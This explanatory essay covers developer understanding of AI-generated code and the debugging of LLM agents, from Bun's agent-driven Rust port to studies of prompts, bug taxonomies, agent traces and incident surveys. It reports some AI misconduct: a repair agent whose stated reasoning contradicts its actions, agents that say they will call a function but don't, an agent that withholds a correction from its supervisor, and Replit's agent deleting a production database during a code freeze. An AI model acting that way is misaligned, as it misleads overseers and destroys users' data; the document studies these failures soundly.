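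Developers can misjudge their speed without misjudging their understanding, and people in the comprehension experiments often noticed at least part of what they had missed. Still, a recording of a developer checking the code carefully is stronger evidence than the developer's own statement that they did.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Agents sometimes write more code than anyone can read in time. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. He had written it in a language called Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes supervising up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude as they translated 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 11 days. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he is describing his employer's product.

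Suppose that a person can read 400 lines an hour with reasonable care. Reading the original code once would take

535,496 ÷ 400 ≈ 1,340 hours

or more than 33 forty-hour weeks. Eleven days contain only 264 hours, so someone reading day and night would have to get through about 2,000 lines an hour. The finished change was longer than the original, with 1,009,272 added lines, which would take about 2,520 hours to read. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so each minute of their work would take a person more than three hours to read.

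Sumner relied on a mixture of other checks:

- Bun's existing tests make more than a million individual checks. They are written in TypeScript, so they could test the Rust version too. All of them passed before Sumner merged the change, and he says he didn't skip or delete any.
- At least two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They could see the change but not the reasoning behind it, and their instructions were to assume it was wrong. One of them caught code that would have released the same piece of memory twice.
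- Sumner watched the agents' output for mistakes. When he found a recurring one, he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.
- He also read many parts of the old and new code side by side.

These checks depended on a program the team already understood. The agents translated it as literally as they could, and Sumner says anyone who understands the Zig code understands the Rust code. In Naur's terms, the team could keep its theory of the program. Peter has no older version of his harness to compare with, and no tests that people built up over years before an agent worked on the code.

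In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, points out that the same tests had missed the bugs that made Sumner want to leave Zig, and asks why they should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed code. "Unreviewed" is an overstatement, since AI reviewers went over every line and Sumner read some of the code himself. But the objection is still strong, because the tests, like Peter's two hundred bookings, cover only what somebody thought to check.

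Sumner reports that the port caused 19 known regressions, meaning features that worked before and then didn't. In one, a placeholder number that an agent had left in the code cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the new limit. In another, a line looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust left a necessary step out of the version that users run. Someone comparing the two files by eye could easily have missed that too.

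Sumner says the team has fixed all 19, and that the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June 2026, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of Rust files inside the released program. With so many users, common failures should show up quickly, but rare ones may take much longer. The team now looks for these by feeding generated inputs to parts of Bun around the clock. When an input causes a failure, Claude proposes a fix. By July it had proposed about 15, few enough for people to review.

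## Studies of developers who build software on language models

Developers whose products send prompts to a language model can't read the model line by line, the way Sumner's team could have read the new Bun given enough time. Researchers have interviewed and observed these developers, classified the bugs they report, and examined records of what their agents did.

### Fifty questions about a prompt

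Liang and colleagues, who created the fictional developer Peter, studied what real developers in his position need to know. In 2024 they interviewed 16 people who had built software around prompts, and asked each of them what questions they would put to a magical system that remembered every prompt and output. In spring 2025 they watched eight developers change prompts in their own projects for up to an hour each. From the interviews and observations, they compiled 50 questions that a developer may need to answer while changing a prompt, such as which examples the prompt handles badly or whether an edit made anything worse. Fifty people, including those eight, then rated the questions in a survey and suggested 27 additions, all of which the list already covered.

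The researchers also went through the features of 72 tools, from spreadsheets and code editors to research prototypes and the developer platforms of OpenAI and Anthropic. They found no tool that addressed 16 of the questions. Four of those 16 were among the questions that developers rated as most frequent or most useful to have answered:

- Which other parts of the prompt are related to the part I'm interested in?
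- Where is the code that this part of the prompt relies on?
- How representative are my test examples?
- Which part of my change might have caused this behaviour?

Peter needs all four answers when he adds "always confirm the country" to his prompt. For example, the prompt may already contain an instruction to ask as few questions as possible, which would conflict with the new one.

Between 80% and 90% of the people who rated these questions said a tool that answered them would be very or extremely helpful. However, people rated a question only if they had already called the broader task frequent or worth supporting. For example, 91% of raters said they often need to find the code behind a prompt, but only 45% of the whole group said they often need to do the broader task of understanding a prompt's dependencies. The count of 16 is also a judgement, because the researchers relied on papers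 and documentation and didn't test the tools. A coding agent can search a program for the code that builds a prompt, so that gap may be smaller in practice. The last question is harder for any tool to answer, because the parts of a prompt are entangled.

One of the eight developers spent almost the whole session on the question about code. This developer was building a coding agent and wanted to shorten the text it sent to the model. They spent more than 55 minutes on ordinary code, working out how the program created the prompt and processed the material it added. They had built only one program with an embedded prompt before, so someone more experienced might have been quicker.

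### Trial and error in place of explanation

The most frequent task in the survey was trying out fixes, which 81% of developers said they did often or always. Only 24% said the same about asking a model to explain its behaviour. Similarly, 28 of the 72 tools suggest or make changes to a prompt, but only two help a developer find the part that may be causing a problem, and four offer explanations from a model.

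Developers mostly judged the results by eye. One switched between a web agent's old and new outputs, and another put screenshots side by side. An interviewee copied a whole file for each new version, ran it and pasted the results into a spreadsheet, and said that doing this for a hundred versions would be "insane". People also lost track of what they had tried. The developer of a video game agent had to look up on GitHub which model an earlier run had used. Only two participants could recover the reason for an earlier change, one from memory and one from a spreadsheet, so prompts can evidently build up intent debt as quickly as code does.

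A developer can improve a prompt by trial and error without knowing why a change works, but needs enough trials to tell improvement from luck. Suppose Peter's current prompt gets 80% of difficult bookings right and a new one would get 90% right. If he tries each prompt on ten bookings, the new prompt has a 38% chance of scoring no higher than the old one. With a hundred bookings each, the chance falls to about 3%.

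Developers also need representative examples, because the trials have to resemble real use. One interviewee warned that a developer without varied test data will build a prompt that is "really good on the inputs you have". Developers whose programs sorted things into categories could test fairly systematically, and one plotted the wrong answers as a heat map to look for patterns. Those whose programs produced open-ended outputs were more likely to change something and see what happened. The developer of the game agent also had difficulty measuring progress, because they counted a run as a success only if the agent finished the level, which hid smaller improvements.

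### What agent developers ask for help with

Study participants may not have typical problems. In *What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?* (2025), Asgari, Panichella and colleagues examined 3,191 Stack Overflow posts about agents and 64,098 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 18 agent projects on GitHub. They used software to group the texts by shared words, then checked samples by hand.

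On Stack Overflow, the largest group of questions was about installing software and resolving package conflicts. These problems were also among the quickest to solve. Questions about retrieval, where a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, took much longer.

| Topic on Stack Overflow | Median hours to an accepted answer | Questions with no accepted answer |
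|---|---|---|
| Installation and package conflicts | 11.7 | 78.5% |
| Reliability and evaluation | 16.9 | 77.2% |
| Prompts and output formats | 21.5 | 83.6% |
| Running agents and connecting them to services | 22.5 | 82.7% |
| Controlling the order of steps and agents | 46.9 | 88.4% |
| Preparing and storing documents for search | 65.4 | 80.5% |
| Designing and running retrieval | 87.4 | 88.4% |

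Retrieval may be hard partly because a bad answer can come either from the search finding the wrong passages or from the model misusing the right ones.

About 83% of agent questions had no accepted answer, compared with 52% for mobile apps and 48% for security in earlier studies. The comparison exaggerates how hard agents are, because some of those studies date from 2016 and many developers now ask a chatbot instead. The differences between agent topics are more informative, since those questions were posted in the same few years.

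Which problems stay unsolved longest on GitHub depends on whether one measures the share of issues still open or the time taken to close them. Issues about enforcing templates and rules had the highest share still open of any topic, at 45%, but those that were closed took a median of about two days. Issues about breakages in LangChain, a popular library for building agents, took a median of 98 days to close, yet fewer than 1% were still open. This may be because the project closes inactive reports after a fixed period, whether or not anyone has solved them.

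A relatively high 16% of issues about coordinating agents were still open, and the rest took a median of 15 days to close, compared with about ten hours for resolved issues about workflows and user interfaces. In one issue about coordination, agents built with Microsoft's Semantic Kernel library wrote that they would call a function but never called it, although the developer had configured the tool correctly.

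### How many of the bugs come from the model

Many of these problems seem like ordinary software problems. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,268 bug-related posts and pieces of code by the bug's type, cause and effect. Most came from Stack Overflow, and the rest from GitHub and the forums of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

| Type of bug | Stack Overflow | GitHub |
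|---|---|---|
| Faulty program logic | 22.6% | 30.2% |
| Faulty, missing or conflicting libraries | 18.8% | 16.7% |
| Wrong settings | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Wrong arguments in a function call | 11.2% | 6.0% |
| Prompts | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Asking a model for something it can't do | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| Reading the model's output | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Other | 13.4% | 21.8% |

The three types of bug most closely tied to the model (prompts, unsuitable models and unreadable output) make up about 16% of those on Stack Overflow and 8% on GitHub. Most of the others could occur in any program, although agents make some of them more likely. LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data, released more than 140 versions in 2024, and each release could break software that depended on the library.

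This is good evidence that developers spend a lot of time on ordinary defects, but it probably understates how much trouble models cause. About 61% of the bugs on Stack Overflow crashed the program, which produces an error message that a developer can search for and post. An assistant that makes a booking for the wrong San José gives no error message. Islam and colleagues also left out posts that gave too little information about the problem, and unexplained behaviour is especially hard to describe well.

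The categories can also hide the model's part in a bug. The faulty logic category includes missing checks, and for changes on GitHub, the researchers treated the code before the fix as the bug. If Peter responded to the wrong booking by adding a check to his harness that compares the two countries, his change would look like a fix for a logic bug, even if the model had caused the mistake.

The symptoms described in a post were a weak guide to the bug's cause. The researchers built an agent to label the bugs and tested it on the Hugging Face posts. Its labels matched a person's 39% of the time when it had only a post's title and text, and 59% when it also had the replies, including those that contained the solution.

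Islam and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the best of three coding agents resolved 32% of ordinary software issues but only 3% of issues in agent software. Those tools were early, and today's would do far better on both. The gap could mean that bugs in agent software are harder to fix, or only that the tools had less information about new and fast-changing libraries.

The large share of ordinary defects is another reason for a builder to check the harness first.

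### What a recorded run shows and omits

A developer usually needs a record of an agent's run to look for a fault in it. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, studied 120 of these records from three agents that fix bugs in code: RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. Each step in a record has the model's stated reasoning, an action such as running a test, and the result. The researchers labelled about 14,000 connections between these parts, for instance whether an action matched the reasoning before it.

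Failed runs tended to repeat actions. In RepairAgent's failed runs, 11.3% of actions repeated the previous one, compared with 5.3% in its successful runs. Actions that ignored the result just before them were also more common, at 6.5% compared with 0.9%. A builder can use these patterns without understanding the model. For example, if a run sends the same hotel search three times, Peter's harness could stop it and pass the customer to a person.

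Bouzenia and Pradel acknowledge that a pattern associated with failure may not cause it. An action didn't match the stated reasoning in 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs and one of its 10 successful runs. But the failed runs had more chances for a mismatch, because they averaged 40 steps and the successful ones 22. Even at the successful runs' rate of 0.8% per step, about 27% of 40-step runs would contain a mismatch, so run length could account for much of the difference.

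Records also leave out things a builder would want to know. For example, the stated reasoning may not describe what produced the action. At step 5 of one run, RepairAgent's stated reasoning was that its fix had worked and all the tests had passed. It then tried to refine the fix and submitted an empty one. At step 6, its stated reasoning was that the earlier fixes hadn't worked, and it continued until step 38, although it had already found the correct patch. The record shows where the run went wrong, but not why the model submitted an empty fix.

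Someone skimming the record may also mistake a problem in the harness, the ordinary code around the model, for a problem in the model. In several of AutoCodeRover's failed runs, the harness couldn't parse the model's reply at some steps. The agent appears to be getting nowhere, but a more lenient parser might have handled some of those replies.

Some builders don't look at the exact text that the model received, which is the most useful part of the record. Liang and colleagues watched eight developers, and only one used a dedicated tool to see this text. Others printed it and read it, and the developer of a coding agent struggled to follow it because it contained so much code.

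### Finding the step that caused a failure

The search gets harder when a product divides its work among several agents that send each other messages. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, give an example in which one agent supervises another that operates a phone app:

1. The supervisor tells the phone agent to log in with an email address as the username.
2. The phone agent reads the app's documentation and finds that the username should be a phone number.
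3. It uses the email address anyway, and doesn't tell the supervisor what it has found.
4. The login fails. The supervisor doesn't ask for clarification, and the task fails too.

The first mistake was the supervisor's instruction. The phone agent then had the information to correct it but didn't pass it on. The login system worked correctly, but the error appears there, so a builder who looked only at the login might suspect the password or the phone service.

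Cemri and colleagues treat this as withheld information, which puts the fault with the phone agent. Withheld information is one of 14 kinds of failure in their taxonomy, MAST, which they divide into three broad groups: poor specification or design, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of the result. According to the abstract of the conference version, they developed the taxonomy by closely analysing 150 runs and used it to build a collection of more than 1,600 labelled runs from seven systems for building groups of agents.

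Builders can use a taxonomy to name what went wrong, and they may need to read only a fairly small number of failed runs to find the main kinds of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 11 categories and 26 narrower types. Random samples of 50 runs contained all 11 categories and about 81% of the types. Finding the rarest types took thousands of runs.

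Naming a kind of failure still doesn't locate it in a particular run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well people and models can do that. They define an error as decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. In their notation, Z is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. An error by agent i at step t of a run τ is decisive if

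Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

where τ^(i,t) is the same run with that step corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause. By this rule, the phone login probably failed because of the supervisor's first instruction, since the right username would have let the phone agent log in. The two studies could therefore blame different agents for the same failure, and a builder could reasonably fix either one.

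Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours identifying which agent and step caused each failure, or roughly 27 minutes per run. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers, and discussed these until everyone agreed. When an agent had failed to find something on the web, the experts had to visit the same sites to see whether the information was there, because the logs alone weren't enough to tell.

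The answers are also less exact than the definition, because the experts judged from the evidence what a correction would have done. Their instructions allowed "some subjectivity" and told them to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, which may not be the agent that made the earliest one.

The researchers then had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways. The table averages the results over two types of system, and over tests with and without the right answer to the original task.

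| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeatedly choose the half with the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Read one step at a time until an error appears | 32.1% | 14.2% |

Reading the whole log was the best way to find the agent responsible for a failure, but it was worse than guessing for finding the step that caused it. Accuracy on steps fell close to zero for the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. The results could still be useful to a builder. In 43% of the runs from a carefully hand-built system, the chosen step was within five steps of the right one. All three methods also identified the agent that caused the most failures in that system, which may be all a builder needs to decide which agent to improve first.

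GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models would do. Researchers in 2026 have also worked on making the test more reliable. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. The dataset's creators planted errors in successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so they knew the cause of each failure without having to judge it. A method might detect signs that an error was planted, so *BLADE* (2026) removed data that gave away the location of the errors before comparing methods.

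Real failures don't always have one cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a set of 289 expert-labelled examples that allows for several views of what went wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that several models, given the same final answers and the same correct answers, could disagree about the type of failure. It also reports that failed runs often finish without any error message.

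A builder should therefore treat a model's diagnosis as a suggestion and test it by correcting the suspected step and running the system again from there. A single rerun isn't enough, and the builder also needs to compare the results with reruns in which nothing was changed. Suppose Peter corrects a step and nine out of ten reruns succeed. If six out of ten also succeed without the correction, the nine successes are much weaker evidence that the step caused the failure than they first seemed.

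### Designing agents that need less explanation

Builders can avoid some of this work by giving an agent fewer choices. Among the three agents that Bouzenia and Pradel studied, AutoCodeRover searches for the relevant code, locates the fault and writes a fix, in roughly that order, and took about six steps on average. OpenHands, which has more freedom, averaged 29 steps, with a limit of 100, and processed about 52 times as much text per run. A developer can read a six-step run quickly but might need most of an afternoon to read one with a hundred steps.

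Short runs also have a drawback. The version of AutoCodeRover in the study stopped after writing a fix, without running any tests, while RepairAgent had to test every fix and could take up to 40 steps. The agents used different models and did not all work on the same bugs, so the study doesn't establish which design is best. Each limit is a rule in ordinary code, though, so its builder can be sure that it holds whatever the model does.

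Asgari and colleagues recommend making such rules explicit, including the order of steps, when to retry and when to stop. Peter could write a harness that always searches for hotels, checks that the hotel's country matches the request, asks the customer to confirm, and only then pays. The model would still write the messages and work out the city and dates, but it couldn't skip the country check or pay before the customer confirmed. If a booking went wrong, he would have far fewer possible sequences of events to check.

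Asking the customer is a better check than having Peter approve each booking. The customer knows which San José they meant and has only one booking to look at. Peter would see hundreds, nearly all of them correct, and would probably soon stop reading them carefully, like the operators Bainbridge described.

This design is less flexible. A request to move the flight, keep the hotel for one night and add a second city may not fit a fixed sequence of steps. Peter can send such requests to a person, or he can let the agent choose its own steps, which will make its failures harder for him to explain.

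## What developers and teams report in surveys and interviews

Many developers say that AI has widened what they can do. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked software developers at Microsoft in August 2026 whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. Of the 331 people whose answers the researchers analysed, 45% described doing familiar work faster, although the question was about new abilities. Another 36.9% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12.4% described work that exists only because of AI, such as directing agents. The remaining 5.7% didn't name a specific task.

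Most of the people who took on work they couldn't do before had lacked the skill, knowledge or capacity for it. One could work only on the back end, the part of a product that runs on servers, and can now work on the whole product. Others had put work off because it would have taken too long. One developer spent an hour automating a set of tedious web updates that would have taken 80 hours by hand, and said they would never have made the updates otherwise.

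Some answers go against the idea that AI reduces developers' understanding. About 35% mentioned learning or taking in information faster, although this includes summarising emails and meetings. One person reported being able to start work on a new codebase within 30 minutes, when getting to know one used to take several days. But a developer can start work on a program without knowing how it fits together. The students in Qiao's study also worked faster on an unfamiliar application with Copilot, but their comprehension scores didn't improve. They were using Copilot to add a feature, and someone who asks an AI to explain the code might learn more.

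Microsoft sells AI coding tools and employs three of the paper's six authors. The researchers invited 4,000 randomly chosen developers, and 355 replied. The 122 people who described work beyond their reach are 3% of everyone invited. The share would be 95% if every developer missing from the analysis had said the same. Both extremes are implausible, but the survey can't narrow the range much.

Based on the survey answers and earlier research, Choudhuri and colleagues also warn that developers may become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge. Their question was about gains, so the survey can't show how many developers are losing their judgement.

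### What practitioners complain about

Tavantzis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding" together with terms for AI and software development. Of the 76 sources they kept, 58 are articles by individual practitioners and 11 come from companies.

According to these sources, a gap in understanding often goes unnoticed while the program works. People discover it when they have to change the code, explain it or deal with an incident. Engineers hesitate, or avoid parts of the system they no longer trust. Teams may also mistake the gap for messy code, as Storey's students did.

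The sources give several reasons why the gap grows:

- Agents produce code faster than a team can form a picture of it, so reviewers read less closely.
- Generated code looks polished, which makes reviewers less suspicious. One practitioner describes an instinctive "This seems fine" on opening an AI-assisted pull request.
- Deadlines favour accepting code over studying it.
- Once a team has accepted code that is more complicated than necessary, it becomes harder to see that the complexity isn't needed.

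One practitioner contrasts a ten-minute fix by somebody who understands the system with a "four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody does. Others report anxiety or a loss of pride in their work, including a former "craftsman" who now feels like a factory manager. Some have found that they spend less time writing code but more time reviewing it, so features reach users no sooner.

The review describes these complaints but does not measure how common they are. The same articles could have been written whether 2% or 60% of developers had these problems, because developers who are satisfied with how well they know their code have little reason to write about it. The Microsoft survey has the opposite bias. Both sources can be accurate, and the same developer could have contributed to both, but subtracting one from the other makes no sense.

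### Accounts with a common origin

The 76 sources are not all independent, because many respond to an influential blog post about cognitive debt that Storey published in February 2026. The monthly number of sources peaked at 16 in March, when Osmani also published his essay on comprehension debt. Tavantzis and colleagues left out articles that only restated Storey's position, but they also tested their search by checking that it found a list of posts they already considered important, including two by Storey, who is one of the review's nine authors.

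Suppose somebody counted these sources to estimate how common a complaint is. If n accounts have an average correlation of r with each other, they contain about as much information as this many independent accounts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.1, which is an invented but fairly modest value, 76 sources are worth about nine.

Augment Code, which sells coding agents, surveyed 219 engineering leaders for *The State of AI-Native Engineering in 2026* (2026) and used Storey's three kinds of debt to organise their worries. The fact that the results fit these categories doesn't confirm Storey's model, because the categories came from Storey and not from the people who answered.

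These accounts may still be true. A popular post can give people a name for something they had already noticed, and the programmer Jason Gorman wrote about comprehension debt in September 2025, before Storey's post. The most useful accounts include details that Storey couldn't have supplied, such as a particular bug and how long it took to find. Accounts from people who weren't responding to any post also help.

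### Students and junior developers

*Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) examines 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden. Over eight weeks, teams of four to six built an app with features such as mood tracking, step counting and a leaderboard, using any AI tools they liked. The diaries didn't count towards their grades, so the students had less reason to write what a teacher wanted. Ahmad took the term "comprehension debt" from Gorman, and none of the students he quotes uses it.

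Ahmad describes students who pasted whole layout files into ChatGPT, described what they wanted and used the file that came back. This worked until they had to change the code. One then found it hard to understand even the simplest syntax. Other students got code that didn't fit, because the chatbot couldn't see the rest of their project. Coding agents, which can read a whole project, have probably made this less common. Some students turned to AI instead of reading documentation or tracing errors themselves, and some accepted wrong code because they didn't know enough to spot the mistake. But some used AI to understand more. One rewrote generated code and made sure they understood it before using it.

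Ahmad doesn't say how many students did each of these things, and some of the quotations are weak examples. One student quoted on dependence called ChatGPT a crutch "that I tried my hardest to avoid", and several quoted on missing checks were recommending that people check. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review that discusses the diaries, points out that a learner who uses AI heavily can build up little debt if they check and explain the code, while a single critical component that nobody understands can create a lot.

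Junior developers in paid jobs describe themselves as more careful. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers at Brazilian companies. They decided whether to give a task to AI mainly by whether they could check the result. One used AI only for tasks they already knew how to do. The interviewees tended to keep architecture and business rules, such as how a bank calculates a fee, for themselves.

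By this rule, the developers who know least should use AI least, but Ahmad thinks students often turn to it because they don't know enough. Junior developers may really be more careful than students, since their mistakes can reach a paying client. But the interviewees may also be less careful than they say. They used AI to work with libraries they didn't think were worth studying. On a financial project, one of them let AI implement a rule he hadn't mastered, and the team had to undo the change after the client noticed the error. Nearly all the interviewees said that AI makes people dependent, but nearly all denied that it had happened to them.

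Several interviewees expected to learn less than earlier developers did. Bastos and Ribeiro describe a "formative paradox", in which employers increasingly want juniors who can judge code, a skill people used to develop by writing it. The interviewees also said getting a first job had become harder, although only some blamed AI, and hiring had slowed for other reasons too.

LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You’re only measuring one* (2026) seems to offer stronger evidence. It describes a survey of 96 former interns at Infobip, a communications technology company. Those who interned in summer 2023 or earlier rated their technical growth at 2.50 points on average, compared with 1.56 for those who started in winter 2024 or later. Tereza Jurić, who helps run the programme, thinks AI removed the struggle that people learn from.

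Time since the internship could explain the whole gap, which seriously weakens the comparison. The survey asked people to rate their skills at the start of the internship and now. If growth is the difference between those ratings, the earlier interns have had about three years after finishing to improve, and some of the later ones less than a year. Jurić also mentions two recent interns who used AI daily. One asked follow-up questions about the code and grew by 3 points, while the other accepted it with little review and didn't grow. This fits what Shen and Tamkin saw in their recordings, but it is only two people.

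### When one person holds the knowledge

In the course where Storey watched a student team stall by its eighth week, one team depended on a single member. Storey told LeadDev that this student supervised the AI that wrote the code, and that the others couldn't work on the code. When asked for a change, the student admitted they couldn't make it because each attempt broke something else.

This team seemed to have one member who could fill the gaps in everyone else's knowledge. The others may have felt little need to learn the code because they thought that person knew it. A team can therefore believe that one member understands the code when nobody does, and may find out only when it asks that person to change it.

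AI can also reduce the conversations through which teams learn who knows what. In 12 of the 13 Brazilian interviews, junior developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which syntax to use. They asked about business rules and design instead, which is probably a better use of a senior developer's time. A developer at Microsoft also saw it as a benefit that they could learn "without bothering my boss or my peers." But according to LeadDev, senior developers no longer find out what junior developers are struggling with.

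Van Heesch's focus group described the risk of an organisation being responsible for code it doesn't fully understand. This can happen even in a very capable team. Each developer might be as skilled as ever, but none of them has studied, for example, the code that handles refunds.

People don't seem to reject responsibility for code that AI helped write. In *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026), Seo, Deldari and Mentis studied 30 people. The more AI contributed, the less the participants felt that the code was theirs, but their willingness to be accountable for it in a live system stayed fairly stable. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), a survey about the future of code review, found that developers expected people to remain accountable even if tools did part of the judging, and some expected to have to "review the AI review".

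Accountability helps most when the accountable person can act on it. Peter would certainly take the blame for the room in the wrong San José, and the customer would have someone to complain to, but that wouldn't help Peter find the fault.

### Mentors who can't tell what newcomers know

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and improve, depend on newcomers who become experienced enough to run them. Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on such projects with the help of mentors, and some later return as mentors. In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) analysed 194 replies about AI on the programme's private mailing list, from people in 25 organisations. They also interviewed 15 mentors and administrators, chosen to include both enthusiasts and critics of AI.

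Mentors used to judge applicants' understanding by their proposals and first contributions, but these now reveal much less. One mentor chose an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that the applicant couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Asking questions doesn't always help either. Another mentor asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer.

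Mentors therefore spend more time checking work and less time teaching. One mentor described contributors who submitted 5,000 lines and expected a complete review within two days. Another, whose project required people to disclose their use of AI, estimated that extra tests added 20% to 30% to review time. One organisation left the programme because it couldn't keep up. If enough mentors leave, there will also be fewer people to train the next mentors.

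AI helped some mentors too. One used it to prepare introductory material and answer newcomers' questions, and another said they would have struggled to manage the time without its summaries. It could also give contributors immediate feedback, although one mentor found that it caught syntax problems but missed mistakes in the project's logic.

Xing and colleagues didn't interview any newcomers, so the study is better evidence of what mentors can see than of what newcomers have learned. A mailing list also attracts people with something to complain about. But even if mentors are wrong about how much newcomers learn, being unable to tell who understands the code is still a problem, because they have to spend time finding out.

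### What large surveys ask

The biggest surveys provide little information about how well builders understand their systems. Choudhuri and colleagues report that 90% of technology professionals said they used AI at work in the 2025 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on how teams deliver software. That figure doesn't distinguish people who read every generated line from those who read none.

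In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of about 49,000 people, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, up from 31% in 2024 (Tech Brew, 2025). These figures don't measure understanding. Developers who distrust a tool may read its code more carefully, and so understand it better than those who trust it.

In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a smaller survey from April, 37% of respondents said they used agents at work every day, up from 14% in the 2025 survey.

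Comparisons between years can mislead because the survey questions change. Our World in Data notes that until 2025 Stack Overflow asked, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" In 2026 it asked about "AI tools or AI agents in your role at work", and respondents selected the kinds they used. Someone who uses a chatbot only to write emails might answer no to the old question but report using AI in response to the new one.

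Our World in Data also points out that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, so its respondents aren't a random sample of developers, and a large sample doesn't correct for this. Not everyone answers every question either. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) has 30,903 responses, but only 18,876 to its question about job satisfaction.

A question in a much smaller LeadDev survey, described in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), comes closest to measuring comprehension. Of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

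The other 74% didn't necessarily understand the code poorly, since some may have been fairly confident. Respondents who manage engineers may not read much code of either kind. The survey also found that 47% of respondents worked for organisations that rely on agents to review code those agents wrote, though a person may also review it. Only 14% said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI code and applied them consistently. Respondents can judge their organisation's rules better than the limits of their own knowledge.

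Developers are good sources on their own confidence, worries and reasons. An engineer's fear of touching the payment code will affect the team's work whether or not the fear is justified. Developers are weaker sources on how well they understand the code, since self-ratings in the experiments only roughly matched test results, and the developers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster. None of these surveys tested a representative sample of developers on the code they ship, so they can't show how many developers understand it.

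### The "four in five" outage figure

The widely repeated statistic that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code comes from a survey for Undo, which sells tools that record a running program so that engineers can replay what went wrong. Deslandes (2026), in *AI ate the easy bugs. Undo’s CTO isn’t worried*, describes the company's business as untangling code that no human understands. Undo therefore benefits if companies worry about this problem. An independent research firm, Coleman Parkes, carried out the survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

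*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a July and August 2026 survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases. Of these leaders, 81% linked at least one outage or other incident in a live system over the previous six months to their organisation's AI coding tools. These companies are a narrower group than organisations in general, an incident can be much less serious than an outage, and a link doesn't mean that AI caused the incident.

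Even if every answer is accurate, the figure doesn't show that AI code is less reliable. Suppose that AI writes 30% of a company's code, that this code is exactly as likely to cause an incident as the rest, and that the company has five unrelated incidents in six months. The chance that AI code causes at least one of them is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

A company that uses AI for much of its code should expect some of its incidents to involve AI, even if AI-written code is no more likely to cause incidents than human-written code. Comparing incidents per change for AI-written and human-written code of similar difficulty would be more informative.

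Stokel-Walker also reports that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineering teams fully understand it. Leaders estimated this figure based on what they think other people understand, and there is no matching estimate for human-written code. Full understanding is also hard to achieve in any large system.

The leaders said their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Stokel-Walker attributes this largely to code that teams don't yet understand. That is a reasonable guess, but engineers who maintain old and complicated systems may have spent most of their time debugging before AI too. The survey also found that 79% of leaders see no faster release cycles than before AI. This finding is more useful because it compares the present with the past, although it relies on the leaders' memory.

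## Incident reports from companies that use AI to build or run software

The survey behind the "four in five" figure counted incidents but did not describe them. Accounts of individual failures are more useful here because they sometimes record what people believed about a system just before it failed. In the best-documented failures involving AI, an agent changed a live system or an engineer followed an AI tool's advice, and none clearly began with code that nobody had read.

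### A code freeze at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which builds and hosts software. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted his live production database.

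Lemkin expected the agent to follow his instructions. But an instruction is only text that influences a model's next output, and it can't block a command the way database permissions can. According to *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026), Replit later acknowledged that it hadn't separated development and production data well enough. The agent could therefore reach live data while doing development work.

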